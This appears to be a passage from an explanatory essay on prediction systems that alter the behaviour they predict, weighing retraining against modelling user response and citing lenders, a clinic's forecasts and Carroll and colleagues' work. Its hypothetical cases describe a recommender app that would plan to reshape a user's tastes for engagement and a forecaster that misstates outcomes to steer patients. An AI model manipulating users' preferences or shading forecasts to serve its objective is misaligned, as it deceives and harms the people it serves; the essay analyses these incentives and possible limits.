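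These arguments are about what a system's objective rewards, and they don't show that any recommender or chatbot in use has learned to change its users in this way. The experiment with a slanted writing assistant showed that software can shift people's stated opinions, but the researchers chose the slant. To find out whether its recommender changes users, a company would need a comparison group, because clicks rise both when the recommender learns a user's taste and when it alters that taste.

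### Retrain, model or hold back?

The advantage of retraining over modelling the response is that it needs no theory of why people respond and also picks up changes unrelated to the model. It is a reasonable choice when the response is weak, mistakes do little harm and outcomes arrive quickly. A company can check how strong the response is by deploying slightly different versions of the model to random groups and measuring how much the data change. Updating in small steps also helps, for the same reason that modest interventions by a central bank leave old equations usable.

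Retraining is a poor choice when each mistake is expensive, as with the lender that lost $30,000 in a day, or when outcomes take months to appear. Björkegren and colleagues note that lenders who rely on retraining also tend to keep their rules secret, which conflicts with the public's demand for explanations. If a rule has to be public, the Kenyan results support modelling the response first. Retraining can then correct the model's errors, provided that each update also accounts for the response. Otherwise, an ordinary method would return to relying on easily changed behaviours, even if its data were collected under a robust rule.

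Neither approach limits what a system may do with its influence, so the designer has to add the limits. The clinic could require its forecasts to be true on average. It would then announce 10, and its loss would rise from 10 to 12.5, which seems worth accepting so that patients can believe the forecast. The designer of Bob's app could stop it from planning more than one day ahead. The app would then never show him the first video, because the first day's score is −100. Carroll and colleagues warn that a short horizon is an imperfect remedy and can create other incentives to influence people.

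In cases like Alice's, a forecast of how she will change is useful if the assistant shows it to her. For example, the assistant could warn her that she will probably ask for fast food within a month, and ask what it should do then. She might still regret her answer later, but she would have given it before the assistant had done anything to change her mind.
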